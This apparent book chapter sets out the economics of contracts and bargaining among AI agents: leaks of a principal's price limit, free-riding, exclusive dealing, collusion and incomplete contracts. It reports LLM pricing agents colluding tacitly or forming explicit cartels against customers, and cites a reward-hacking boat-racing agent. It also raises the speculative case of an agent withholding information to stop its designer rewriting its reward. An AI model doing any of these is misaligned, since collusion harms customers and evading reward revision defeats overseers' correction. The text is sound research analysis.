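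Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, measured how much an agent loses by revealing its principal's limit, using a simulated opponent that offers exactly that limit once it learns it. A simple rule-based agent captured 70% of the gain available to it. When Liu added one sentence stating the limit, the agent captured nothing. Among 17 language models with downloadable weights, agents stated their principal's limit in 2% to 80% of negotiations, depending on the model. All but one model revealed the limit more often than it accepted a deal that violated it. One agent asked for a $165 credit on a bill while mentioning that its client would settle for $145, and got $145.

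Telling agents to keep secrets helps only a little. *MAGPIE* (2025) tested older models in negotiations among several agents and found that explicit instructions lowered the share of private information that Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro leaked by 4 to 5 percentage points. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) found that its methods for reducing leaks made agents more likely to refuse legitimate requests. An agent selling a car might protect the owner's minimum price but refuse to summarise her notes for her. A filter that blocks any message containing that price would avoid some of these refusals, but it would miss hints such as "she seems pretty motivated".

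An agent can also reveal its limit without stating it. *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation* (Rani, 2026) describes an agent that offers $2,600 for insurance, then $2,850, then $2,950. The shrinking steps suggest a budget of about $3,000. In simulations, programs trained on past negotiations could closely estimate the limit from the agent's behaviour alone about 82% of the time. Adding random variation to the offers cut this to between 33% and 40%, although the programs had not trained on randomised offers and might improve if they did. The variation also reduced the share of negotiations that ended in a deal from 97% to 90%, so here too, hiding the limit prevented some trades.

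Leaking private information harms an agent only to the extent that the other side can use it, and so far models have made surprisingly little use of it. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), one agent knew both sides' price limits while the other knew only a range for its opponent's. With all five models tested, the agent that knew less got the better price. When only the seller knew both limits, the buyer took between 58% and 70% of the surplus. Uninformed agents tended to open with extreme demands, while informed ones opened more modestly and conceded more. Nearly every negotiation ended in a deal, which doesn't contradict the theorem because the buyer's range was always above the seller's.

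This weakness may not last. When the researchers trained a small model to maximise its profit, it bargained better but less honestly. Training both sides this way lowered their combined gains. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) warns that a firm automating its purchasing with one model risks repeating that model's mistakes across thousands of negotiations.

An operator can protect principals from leaks by fixing the price in advance, since nothing an agent reveals can then change it. In the uniform example, a fixed price of 1/2 achieves 75% of the ideal gains, compared with 84% for the best possible bargaining. *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee, 2007) proves that a suitable fixed price achieves at least half of the ideal gains if the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value. But the operator has to choose the price from general knowledge of the market,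 because adjusting it to what the agents reveal would again give them a reason to misstate their limits.

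## Agreements among many parties, and harm to outsiders

When only two companies share a cluster, they can settle its use between themselves because their deal affects nobody else. In a larger group, a deal among some members usually affects the rest. Jackson and Wilkie found that a third player can make efficient promises easier to support. But some members may benefit from an agreement without signing it, and the agreement may harm people who never had the chance to sign.

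### Staying out of the agreement

Suppose six companies share a cluster. A new cooling system would cost 10 and be worth 3 to each company, or 18 in total, so building it would create a surplus of 8. If all six agents agree to split the cost equally, each company pays 1.67 and gains 1.33.

If one agent stays away, the other five still gain by going ahead, since each of their companies pays 2 for something worth 3. The absent agent's company pays nothing and gains the full 3. The theorem about single offers avoids this problem by assuming that one refusal cancels the contract for everyone. Dixit and Olson (1997), in *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?*, argue that an agreement is truly voluntary only if each party can also choose not to bargain at all. So in their model, each party first decides whether to take part, and those who do then bargain efficiently among themselves.

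Three companies would gain only 9 from the cooling system, less than it costs, so at least four must join. With four members, each pays 2.5 and has a net gain of 0.5. No member wants to leave, because the other three would then not build the system and the company that left would gain nothing. Neither outsider wants to join, because its net gain would fall from 3 to 1. Having four members is therefore an efficient Nash equilibrium. But each outsider gains six times as much as each member, and nothing in the setup determines which two stay out. Nobody joining is also an equilibrium, since no agent can get the system built by joining alone.

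If the agents can't coordinate, we can look for an equilibrium in which each joins with the same probability p. Write q for 1 − p. An agent's choice matters only if at least three of the other five join:

| Others who join | Probability | Gain from joining | Gain from staying out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10p³q² | 0.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 5p⁴q | 1 | 3 |
| 5 | p⁵ | 1.33 | 3 |

Agents will leave the choice to chance only if joining and staying out are equally good on average. The 0.5 that an agent gains by being the fourth member must therefore balance what it loses by joining when the others don't need it:

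0.5 × 10p³q² = 2 × 5p⁴q + (5/3) × p⁵.

Dividing by 5p³q² and writing r for p/q gives 1 = 2r + r²/3. The positive solution is r = √12 − 3, or about 0.464, so p = r/(1 + r) is about 0.317. The probability that at least four of the six join is

15p⁴q² + 6p⁵q + p⁶ ≈ 0.071 + 0.013 + 0.001 = 0.085.

So the companies build the system about one time in twelve. Each gains 0.11 on average, compared with 1.33 if all six joined.

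Dixit and Olson found that even very small transaction costs can upset the efficient equilibrium in their model. In the cooling example, suppose joining the talks costs 0.02. If all agents join with the same probability, the gain from joining rather than staying out is at most about 0.013 before that cost, whatever the probability. This is too little to cover the cost, so the only symmetric equilibrium left is the one in which nobody joins. Four agents that knew they were the chosen members could still go ahead, since each gains 0.5.

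Smarter agents wouldn't necessarily do better, because none of the six is making a mistake. Tewolde cites a finding that reasoning models become free-riders in repeated public-goods games, benefiting from what others contribute.

Defenders of Coase have two replies, which *Voluntariness and the Coase Theorem* (Ellingsen and Paltseva, 2011) describes and then answers. The first is that the example breaks the theorem's conditions, because the companies that pay have no right to exclude those that don't. The second is that efficient equilibria exist, and it is unclear why the parties couldn't coordinate on one.

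They answer with an example in which the owner can exclude others but no equilibrium without randomising is efficient. Two families on an island want an electricity cable. A good cable costs 32 and is worth 24 to each family, and a basic one costs 25 and is worth 20 to each. If they split the cost of the good cable equally, each family gains 8. But family A can refuse to contribute, knowing that it can buy access later for half of what it is worth to A. Including A's payment, family B then gains 24 − 32 + 12 = 4 from the good cable and 20 − 25 + 10 = 5 from the basic one, so it buys the basic one. A gains 10 instead of 8, and the total gain falls from 16 to 15.

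A refuses because it expects a later deal. Ellingsen and Paltseva show in a more general model that everyone would join at the start if members could never sell access to outsiders. But once the cable is in place, B always gains by selling access. Easier bargaining between agents therefore makes staying out at the start more attractive.

The example depends on A being able to ignore all early offers without making one itself, an assumption Ellingsen and Paltseva admit is debatable. Their later *Confining the Coase Theorem* found the problem only in larger groups.

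### When some pair can always do better

A group can also have trouble agreeing when everyone wants to take part. Suppose three agents can earn 8 by working together, any two can earn 6, and one alone earns nothing. An equal split gives each agent 2.67, but any two of them could leave and earn 6 instead of their combined 5.33. If two leave and take 3 each, the third can offer one of them 3.5 to switch partners and keep 2.5 for itself.

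No other split would be stable either. A pair will leave unless its two members together get at least 6. Adding up the shares of all three pairs counts each agent twice, so the agents would need at least 18/2 = 9 in total, but they have only 8. In game theory, the core is the set of divisions that no group can improve on by leaving, and here it is empty.

The economists Aivazian and Callen used a similar example in 1981 to argue that the Coase theorem can fail with three parties. Two factories, A and B, pollute a laundry and are not liable for the damage. Coase, in *The Coase Theorem and the Empty Core*, restated their figures:

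| Who cooperates | Profit |
|---|---|
| Nobody | $3,000 for A, $8,000 for B, $24,000 for the laundry |
| A and B | $15,000 together |
| A and the laundry | $31,000 together |
| B and the laundry | $36,000 together |
| All three | $40,000 together, with both factories closed |

The three pairs can earn $82,000 in total. Each party belongs to two pairs, so a stable division would need half that amount, $41,000, which is $1,000 more than is available. If the laundry had the right to stop the pollution, it could earn $40,000 without anyone's consent, and no group could offer it more. So the starting rights can determine whether a stable agreement exists, even when bargaining costs nothing and everyone knows the payoffs.

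Coase accepted the arithmetic but doubted that the companies would keep switching partners forever. He worked through six rounds of switching, splitting the gain from each new deal equally, and found that the companies' average profits settled at about $4,333, $9,333 and $25,333. All three would earn more by closing the factories and dividing the $40,000 as $4,750, $9,750 and $25,500. Since they can foresee this, they have good reason to stop switching.

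He also objected that a contract anyone can break at will is hardly a contract. The companies could agree that any factory that reopens pays the laundry $10,000 per period, and that the laundry pays $20,000 per period to any factory it excludes by making a separate deal. Nobody would then gain by leaving. In the three-agent example, two agents that abandon an equal split gain 0.67 between them, so a penalty of more than 0.33 each would deter them from leaving.

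Penalties can preserve an agreement, but they don't determine which agreement the parties sign first. Two of the three agents could quickly sign a binding deal worth 6 and then offer the third a share of the extra 2. If the pair and the third agent split the 2 equally, the third gets 1 and the others get 3.5 each. The outcome is efficient, but every agent has a reason to rush into a pair before the others do. An operator could remove the advantage of speed by letting no deal become binding until a fixed proposal period ends, but the agents would still have to choose among many possible divisions. Ellingsen and Paltseva agree with Coase on the main point, which is that the theory makes no prediction when the core is empty, so an empty core doesn't imply that bargaining will fail.

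### Deals that make refusal worse

The proof that a single proposer reaches an efficient outcome assumed that what each agent would get without a contract is fixed. *Contracting with Externalities* (Segal, 1999) studies the case where one party makes separate offers to several others, and each deal affects those who refuse theirs. The proposer's profit is then the total surplus minus the sum of what each of the others would get by refusing while the rest accept. The proposer can raise this profit by increasing the total surplus or by making refusal worse for the others.

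One of Segal's cases is exclusive dealing. Suppose a cloud provider is the only supplier to three companies and earns 8 from each. A cheaper rival would enter if at least two of the companies were free to buy from it. Each free company would then gain 10, and the provider would earn nothing from the free companies. If no company signs an exclusive contract, the three gain 30 in total and the provider gets 0.

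Now the provider offers each company a small payment to sign. A company that expects the other two to sign knows that its own refusal would not bring in the rival, so it accepts even a cent. All three sign, the provider earns almost 24, and the total is 6 lower than with competition.

Even if the companies trust each other to refuse, the provider can offer two of them slightly more than 10 each, which makes signing better for both whatever the others do. The provider pays just over 20, keeps the rival out and still earns almost 4, while the third company gets nothing. If it had to offer all three the same terms, breaking their trust would cost 30, more than it could earn. Segal (2003) examined rules of this kind in *Coordination and discrimination in contracting with externalities*.

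Segal's general result covers cases where the total surplus depends only on the overall amount of trade. There tends to be too much trade if deals harm those who refuse, as with the exclusive contracts, and too little if deals benefit them, as with the cooling system. If deals don't affect those who refuse, and the proposer commits to its offers publicly, the outcome is efficient.

Secret offers can reduce the parties' combined profit even when each party's payoff from refusing is fixed. Suppose a supplier with no costs sells to two shops, and the retail price is 100 minus the total number of units they sell. Their combined profit is highest, at 2,500, if the shops sell 50 units between them, say 25 each. But once the first shop has paid for its 25 units, the supplier and the second shop do better by secretly raising the second shop's order to 37.5. That shop's revenue rises from 1,250 to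 about 1,406, the first shop's falls to about 938, and the total falls to about 2,344. The first shop can foresee this, so it won't pay the full 1,250 for its units.

But the shops' customers gain from the secret deal, because the price falls from 50 to 37.5. Segal calls the outcome inefficient only because he counts just the contracting parties' profits, and he notes that this kind of efficiency has no moral weight when the contract affects outsiders.

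### Agreements that work at customers' expense

Collusion is cooperation between competitors at their customers' expense. If the players in a game are sellers, they maximise their combined payoff by charging a monopoly price, and a formal contract can hold them to that price as easily as it can stop agents from flooding a queue.

*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) uses a simulated market that shows how much firms could gain by agreeing to keep prices high. Four firms sell similar products that cost 1 to make. If they compete, the price is 1.33 and each earns 0.08. At the monopoly price of 2.05, each earns 0.20. A firm that cuts its price to 1.50 while the others stay at 2.05 earns 0.34. If a contract fined any such firm 0.2, it would keep only 0.14, so all four would hold the price at 2.05. Nearly a quarter of potential customers would then buy nothing, compared with less than 2% under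 competition. By the standard formula for this kind of demand, customers would lose about 0.66 in total, while the firms would gain 0.48.

Lee's agents had no contracts and couldn't communicate. Each saw the last 20 rounds of prices and its own results, and was told to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of coordination. Lee used the cheapest model from each of four providers and tested 11 combinations of them, running each combination 20 times for 200 rounds per run. When all four firms used Claude Haiku 4.5, they captured 79% of the extra profit that a monopoly would bring. The figure was 72% with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 24% with DeepSeek's model. Firms using GPT-5 nano captured none, but only because their prices drifted above the monopoly level and drove customers away.

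*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024) had earlier found similar behaviour in GPT-4. According to Garra's *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), two agents in that study set prices for 300 rounds under one of two instructions, neither of which suggested colluding. Both instructions led to prices above the competitive level, but prices were much higher when the instruction stressed protecting profits than when it mentioned that lower prices could increase sales.

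High prices don't prove that the agents are running a cartel. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, tested for one by copying a market mid-run, making one seller cut its price in the copy, and comparing how its rival behaved in the two versions. Only one of the nine models they prompted to set prices punished the cut. Most followed fixed rules that depended little on what the rival did. Customers overpay either way, but an authority can break up an agreement only if there is one.

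Agents that can communicate make explicit agreements. In one simulation from *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), they agreed on a fixed price in their first messages. According to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's internal business simulations. These agreements don't always last. In another Andon Labs test, described in Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran competing vending machines and could email each other. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it.

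Free-riding weakens cartels too, which protects customers. In Lee's mixed markets, the model that did most to raise prices earned less than its collusive partners, which undercut it by a few cents. A contract could remove this protection by making the partners compensate that model, or by fining anyone who priced below an agreed minimum. Tewolde says researchers are now examining whether mechanisms that support useful cooperation also make harmful collusion easier, as contracts do, at least in theory.

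### What the remedies cost

One remedy is to bring the outsiders into the agreement. In Lee's market, customers lose 0.66 from the monopoly price and the firms gain 0.48, so the customers could pay the firms to compete and still be better off. But there may be thousands of customers, each with little at stake, and each would rather let the others pay. They would face the same problem as the six companies, but with many more parties. The payments would also reward sellers for colluding.

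The six companies could use an all-or-nothing clause, so that nobody builds the cooling system unless everyone signs. A company that refused would then be 1.33 worse off. Segal shows that a proposer can reach an efficient outcome this way if each deal can depend on everyone's answers. But the clause has to bind the other five companies, who would otherwise prefer to go ahead without the one that refused. It would also let a company that really had no use for the cooling system block it.

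Such clauses are more likely to fail as groups grow. Suppose each acceptance has a 1% chance of getting lost. All six acceptances would arrive 94% of the time, but a thousand would all arrive less than once in 20,000 attempts. If the clause allowed for a few missing acceptances, each agent would again be tempted to withhold its own. Segal proves that, as the group grows, even a small amount of such noise can leave each agent with almost no influence on the outcome, and the inefficiency returns.

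Dixit and Olson's remedy is a form of coercion. The operator could hold a vote and charge every company 1.67 if a majority wanted the cooling system. That works well when they all value it at 3. But if four companies valued it at 2 and the other two had no use for it, the four would vote for it because each would gain 0.33. The other two would lose 1.67 each, and the group would spend 10 on something worth 8.

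Paltseva and Ellingsen instead suggest changing who owns what. If the group jointly owns the assets that an action requires, some members can't agree to use those assets while others stay out and benefit. But members also can no longer act alone, even when their action would harm nobody.

The obvious remedy for collusion is to limit what agents may agree to. An operator could refuse to enforce contracts about the prices that sellers charge outsiders. It could also require a supplier to offer every customer the same terms, although this would prevent a discount that only a small customer needs. Neither rule would have affected Lee's agents, which kept prices high without any agreement.

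Telling agents not to collude isn't enough. Garra tested three remedies on pairs of DeepSeek-V3.1 agents. A warning in the instructions lowered prices but left some above the competitive level. Deducting expected damages, which grew with the overcharge, brought prices close to that level, and adding another seller lowered prices the most. Lee describes a separate experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which outside enforcement reduced collusion but a written prohibition did not. However, an authority charging damages in a real market would have to estimate what the competitive price would have been, whereas a simulation can calculate it.

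Restricting what sellers know may also help limit collusion. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, found that two agents told to maximise profit over a long horizon priced 22% above the competitive level. This premium fell to 7% when one agent had less data about its rival's past prices. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, found that agents could keep prices high when they set a price every round after seeing the full price history. Agents that worked from summaries of their own profits and updated their pricing only occasionally moved towards competitive prices. But it may be hard to hide prices from sellers, because buyers need to see prices to compare them, and a seller's agent can usually see whatever a buyer's agent can.

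Having more sellers, or more varied ones, is a less reliable safeguard. In Keppo and colleagues' experiments, prices were 36% above the competitive level with three sellers, 11% with four and 3% with five. Yet Lee's four-seller markets came close to monopoly profits with two of the models. Pairing a language model with a simpler learning algorithm kept prices within 8% of the competitive level in Keppo and colleagues' tests, but pairing a large language model with a smaller one left them 21% above it. Lee found that mixing models from different providers did not reduce collusion by itself, and that adding Gemini tended to increase it. An authority relying on variety would therefore have to test the particular models sellers use, and retest whenever sellers switch models.

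## Incomplete contracts and imperfect agents

Almost every real contract is incomplete, meaning that it leaves open what the parties must do in some of the situations that may arise. A contract against flooding can cover every case because the flooding game has only four outcomes. Companies that share a real cluster may face situations they didn't foresee, such as a power cut that halves its capacity or a new kind of job that clogs the network while barely using the processors.

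Many contracts that look complete are incomplete. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives the example of a contract in which one party promises to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday and the other promises to pay $200. Taken literally, the seller must deliver even if a hurricane has destroyed the crop, and the buyer must pay even if the peas are rotten, though neither of them intended that.

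Some gaps in contracts exist because nobody thought of an event, and others because clauses cost money to write. If an event has one chance in a thousand of happening and would cost the parties $500, a clause about it is worth at most 50 cents to them. Other gaps exist because a court couldn't verify the facts a clause would depend on. Both companies may know that a job ran slowly because one agent scheduled it carelessly, yet be unable to prove to a court that the hardware wasn't at fault. A party may also avoid a subject because raising it would reveal something, as when a company asks what happens if it pays late. Parties sometimes leave a gap on purpose, planning to renegotiate or let a court decide once they know more.

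AI agents should close some of these gaps, because an agent that can draft a clause for a cent can afford to cover a one-in-a-thousand event. But cheap drafting doesn't help when nobody imagined the event, or when the contract depends on a fact that nobody can prove.

### The hold-up problem

Gaps in a contract can cause harm before anything unexpected happens. Suppose company A could adapt its software to run on a machine that company B owns. Adapting the software would cost 6 and create value of 10, but the adapted software would be useless anywhere else. The companies can't describe in advance exactly what access and settings A will need, so they will have to agree on those once the software is ready.

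By then A has already spent the 6. An agreement is worth 10 and no agreement is worth nothing, so an equal split gives each company 5. A foresees ending up with 5 − 6 = −1, so it doesn't adapt the software, and the companies lose a surplus of 10 − 6 = 4. Economists call this the hold-up problem.

B could pay A 3 in advance to adapt the software. If A then did the work, each company would end up 2 better off. But if no court can verify how much work A has done, A does better by keeping the 3 and doing nothing.

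Being able to renegotiate any deal in seconds would not solve the problem for AI agents either. In the standard model of the problem, from *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (Grossman and Hart, 1986), both sides know all the numbers and renegotiation costs nothing. The problem still arises because they bargain after the investor has spent the money.

### Ownership as the right to fill the gaps

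One old remedy is to put both sides under one owner. According to Halonen-Akatwijuka (2016), the economist Oliver Williamson argued that some investments will happen only inside a single firm, but he was less clear about the drawbacks of merging two firms. Grossman and Hart explained both the benefits and the drawbacks by asking who decides in situations the contract doesn't cover.

Specific rights are those a contract lists, and residual rights cover everything else. Owning something means holding its residual rights. Suppose a publisher orders a fixed number of copies from a printer, and the book then sells unexpectedly well. If the contract doesn't mention a second printing, whoever owns the press decides whether to print more. A second printing will probably happen in either case, since both sides can gain from it, but the printer can charge more for agreeing to it if it owns the press.

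In the software example, A could buy the machine. A would then need no one's permission to use it, so A would adapt the software, keep the whole 10 and gain 4.

But B may have plans for the machine too. Suppose B could spend 3 on an improvement to its own work that would be worth 5, and that this also depends on access to the machine. Whoever has to ask for access keeps only half of what it creates:

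| Who owns the machine | A's gain from investing | B's gain from investing | Who invests | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 5 − 6 = −1 | 5 − 3 = 2 | B | 2 |
| A | 10 − 6 = 4 | 2.5 − 3 = −0.5 | A | 4 |
| Both, each with a veto | 5 − 6 = −1 | 2.5 − 3 = −0.5 | Nobody | 0 |

Selling the machine to A therefore solves A's problem but gives B the same one. Selling is still better here, and B will agree to it at any price between 2 and 4. If B's investment instead cost 7 and created 12, B should keep the machine. In general, ownership should go to the party whose unverifiable investment adds more. In his Nobel lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, Hart compares residual control to any other good that can be allocated well or badly, and notes that splitting it between several owners is sometimes best.

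Joint ownership of a single machine does worst in the table, but Cramton and colleagues found that equal shares can make efficient transfers possible when the owners' values are private. An operator choosing between joint and sole ownership therefore needs to know whether private values or unprotected investments are the bigger problem.

An owner can't avoid the cost by promising to interfere only when useful. Grossman and Hart point out that residual rights are by definition powers that nobody could specify in advance, so nobody can write an enforceable promise about how the owner will use them.

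Marginal Revolution's *Oliver Hart, Nobel Laureate* (2016) describes the theory as an important modification of the Coase theorem. Once the companies have invested, bargaining leads them to use the machine efficiently whoever owns it, as Coase argued. But ownership affects which investments they make.

Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole raised a serious objection to the theory. They argued that parties who can foresee their possible payoffs, even if they can't describe the events behind them, could agree in advance on a procedure for reporting what happened and settling accounts. According to an article about Hart's Nobel prize on the economics website VoxEU, this argument led Hart to drop the theory from nearly all his later work. The objection leaves the arithmetic of hold-up intact but makes it less certain that ownership is the best remedy. In *Grossman–Hart (1986) Goes Global*, Antràs reviews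 evidence from international trade and calls it suggestive.

Grossman and Hart observe that an independent insurance agent owns the client list while an employed agent doesn't, and that this affects how much effort each will put into building it. A company that spends months teaching a rented AI agent about its customers is in a similar position. If the provider controls the agent's memory, the provider can raise the price once the company depends on that memory, so the company has less reason to teach the agent well.

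### The reward function as a contract

So far we have assumed that each agent wants exactly what its principal wants. But somebody has to specify what the agent should want, and that specification has gaps too. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each situation, and an agent in training learns to act in ways that raise the total.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, who published a shorter version of their paper in 2019, argue that a reward function is an incomplete contract between the designer and the agent. A complete contract with a worker would fix the pay for every action in every circumstance. A complete reward function would do the same for an AI agent, and designers fail to write one for much the same reasons:

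| Why contracts have gaps | Why reward functions have gaps |
|---|---|
| The parties can't think of every event | The designer can't think of every side effect |
| Drafting costs too much | Engineering costs too much |
| No enforcer can verify some facts | No known training method can teach some goals |
| The parties plan to renegotiate later | The designer plans to revise the reward later |

Their example of a failure is a system that OpenAI trained to score points in a boat-racing video game. It learned to score highly by circling the same targets and never finished the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think designers should expect such gaps in the reward and plan for them, as economists do with contracts, rather than regard them as mere carelessness. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) extends the argument to language models, where designers also have difficulty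 turning complex human values into a reward at all.

Unlike a worker, who arrives with their own interests, an AI agent gets its goals from its designer. But Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that once training has begun, the agent may be pursuing something other than what the designer intended, and each can then gain at the other's expense. An advanced agent that expected its designer to rewrite its reward might withhold information to prevent this. The designer would then be like a party that has to buy its way out of an old contract, though Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield present this part of the analogy as speculative.

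Economic theory also suggests giving the agent a share in everything its work affects, which has been compared to "selling the firm to the agent". An agent that tags photographs for a social network could earn reward for correct tags and for the network's advertising income, and lose reward for bad publicity. This should make the agent serve its company better. It would not make a scheduling agent care about the other company on the cluster, because that company's losses don't appear in its own company's accounts.

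### What interpretation requires

People manage with incomplete contracts because courts and customs supply the missing terms. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield use the example of a robot that earns reward for carrying boxes across a room. If a vase stands in its path, the robot knocks it over, because nothing in its reward concerns vases. A human worker whose contract doesn't mention vases either walks around it. The worker knows that breaking the vase could mean paying for it, losing the job or feeling ashamed, and so acts as if the contract had a clause about vases.

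A rule against breaking things would not be enough. The boxes might hold medical equipment for injured people, in which case nobody would care about the vase. Or the vase might be sacred, and the injured people might believe that breaking it would make them less likely to recover. The agent has to work out how the people around it would judge the action in that situation.

Incompleteness weakens the claim that contracts let agents cooperate without shared values. Suppose companies sharing a computing cluster agree to avoid "unreasonable" loads. Agent A considers a heavy overnight run reasonable and agent B doesn't, so they have a dispute even though both intended to comply. The clause is useful only if both agents can roughly predict how a court or the cluster's operator would read it, which requires some common understanding.

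Agreeing on how to read a contract requires much less than sharing goals. Two companies in a lawsuit want opposite results, yet their lawyers may agree on what the judge is likely to decide. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield treat learning to predict a community's rules and learning what individuals prefer as separate research problems. An agent that doesn't value a vase can still avoid breaking it if it expects to lose something by doing so.

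Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think the outside penalties that restrain people, such as damages and lost business, will be difficult to apply to AI. They suggest building agents that treat a community's expected disapproval as a loss in itself, much as people feel guilt. Such an agent would share a value with others, though a minimal one, since it would avoid whatever the community condemns without needing its own view of why. So the weaker the outside penalties are, the more the way agents read contracts depends on their own values.

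Ownership fills gaps in a contract with less shared understanding than interpretation requires. If everyone knows who owns the vase, the owner can decide what happens to it and nobody needs to interpret the contract. But the owner can then demand a high price for permission, which is the hold-up problem again. Parties that can't predict how a court would read their contract may have to accept that risk.

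### Keeping the letter of a contract

An agent can also comply with every term of a contract and still defeat its purpose. Suppose the companies limit each other to ten jobs a day. Agent A combines a hundred jobs into ten enormous ones, and the cluster is as slow as before. If the companies then cap processor time, the agent can switch to tasks that congest the network. The companies can add a clause for each loophole they find, but a capable agent may find loopholes faster than they do.

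The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that rewarding work that is easy to measure can draw effort away from work that isn't. If a school pays teachers by their pupils' test scores, the teachers may spend less time on creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary can be better. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply this to self-driving cars. It is easy to reward a car for a fast journey but hard to reward it for making room for other drivers, so a strong reward for speed may make the car less courteous. The remedy is to weaken the reward for speed or remove it.

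The same remedy has a drawback in a contract between companies. A milder fine for exceeding ten jobs gives agent A less reason to disguise its work, but also less reason to stay within the limit. The alternative is a clause about purpose, such as a duty not to slow the cluster unreasonably, but someone would again have to interpret it.

### Instructions from the principal

Every deal an agent makes involves two agreements, one between the agent and its principal and one with the other side. In *Governing AI Agents* (2026), the legal scholar Kolt examines the first. He considers a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million within a few months on a retail website. The user doesn't specify which website, which customers the agent may target or how it may advertise.

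The law already has rules for human agents who receive vague instructions. An agent must reasonably infer what the principal wants and, in some circumstances, must ask. But a principal who has to answer constant questions gains little from delegating. The agent also may not use a gap in the instructions to benefit itself or a third party without the principal's consent. Because of this duty of loyalty, the principal doesn't have to write a prohibition for every possible abuse.

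Economists usually rely on pay instead. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, give the example of a mine owner who can't see how hard a miner works. A good find brings in $2,000 and a poor one $500, and hard work raises the chance of a good find from one third to two thirds. At a fixed wage, the miner doesn't work hard. A $100 bonus for a good find makes hard work worthwhile for the miner and raises the owner's expected profit from $1,000 to about $1,433.

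The bonus works because the miner wants the $100. Kolt doubts that incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work as well on AI agents, because their decisions are hard to interpret and they act at great speed and scale. Rauba and colleagues are more hopeful, but their proposal still depends on knowing what an agent is trying to gain.

### Why loyal agents can still fail their principals

Suppose designers solved all these problems and every agent were perfectly loyal. The agents on the cluster would still flood the queue. Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, separate the two kinds of failure. A delegation game consists of one set of actions with two sets of payoffs, one for the agents and one for their principals. Control is a matter of how well each agent serves its own principal, and cooperation is a matter of how well the agents do together.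 Each has two measures, which run from 0 to 1:

| | Measure | What it captures |
|---|---|---|
| **Control** | Individual alignment | How closely an agent's preferences match its principal's |
| **Control** | Individual capability | How much of what an agent could gain, given what the others do, it actually gains |
| **Cooperation** | Collective alignment | How closely the agents' preferences match each other's |
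| **Cooperation** | Collective capability | How much of the possible improvement on the worst equilibrium the agents achieve |

Loyal and competent agents on the cluster score 1 on both measures of control. If they both flood, they score 0 on collective capability, because their total of −4 is no better than the equilibrium. A total of −3 would score 0.5, and a contract that got both to hold back would raise the score to 1.

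Collective alignment takes more work to calculate. With the version of the measure that Sourbut and colleagues use in their experiments, we begin by subtracting each company's average payoff, −1.5, from its payoffs in the four outcomes:

| | Both hold back | Only B floods | Only A floods | Both flood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Company A** | 0.5 | −1.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| **Company B** | 0.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
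| **Average of the two** | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

Each company's row differs from the average row by 1.5 in two outcomes, a distance of √(1.5² + 1.5²), or about 2.12. The length of each company's row, calculated the same way, is √5, or about 2.24. Collective alignment is 1 − 2.12/2.24, or about 0.05.

The cluster scores close to 0, the score of a zero-sum game, but a contract can still halve the companies' losses, so a low score is a poor reason to give up on contracts. Counting the fine of 1.5 as part of the game makes the two companies' payoffs identical and raises the score to 1. Sourbut and colleagues instead leave the game unchanged and count anything that helps agents cooperate, including contracts and customs, as collective capability.

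Principals can end up with almost nothing even when they have perfect control over their agents. In one prisoner's dilemma, loyal and competent agents defect and earn each principal 0.01, when cooperating would have earned each principal 0.99.

Similar preferences aren't enough either. Sourbut and colleagues use the traveller's dilemma to show this. In a common version, two travellers each claim between $2 and $100 for identical lost luggage. The airline pays both the lower amount, plus $2 for whoever claimed less and minus $2 for whoever claimed more. The travellers' payoffs never differ by more than $4, so they have nearly the same interests. But each gains by claiming a dollar less than the other, and the only equilibrium is for both to claim $2. As the range of possible claims grows, the measure of collective alignment approaches 1, while the travellers at equilibrium lose nearly everything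 they could have had.

The main theorem puts a limit on how much the principals can lose. Their average loss, compared with the best they could have had, is at most

D + r × [M + (1 − C) × G] + R.

D grows with the agents' disloyalty, M is what the agents may lose through mistakes, and C is their collective capability. G is the gap between the agents' best average payoff and their average in the worst equilibrium. The factor r converts the agents' payoffs into the principals' units, and R corrects for differences in r between agents. For loyal, competent agents on the cluster, D, M and R are 0 and r and G are 1, so the limit is 1 − C. Without cooperation, C is 0 and the limit is 1, which is exactly what each company loses when both agents flood.

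R matters because agents can be loyal, competent and cooperative and still choose badly for their principals as a group. Suppose the agents maximise the sum of their scores, but agent A scores its company's gains in cents and agent B scores its company's gains in dollars. They prefer an outcome that gives company A $2 and company B nothing (a total score of 200) to one that gives A $1 and B $50 (a total score of 150). Company A prefers that outcome too, so its agent is loyal, but the companies together get $2 instead of $51. A contract that pays in dollars avoids this mistake if both agents value dollars as their companies do.

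Mistakes can also do more harm when several agents interact than when one acts alone. Sourbut and colleagues construct games in which small errors by each agent take the group from the best possible outcome to nearly the worst, although they note that many games are less fragile. They also generated random games and varied one measure of alignment or capability at a time. The principals did better as each measure rose. Alignment mattered more than capability in games with about ten outcomes, probably because it is easy to coordinate in games that small.

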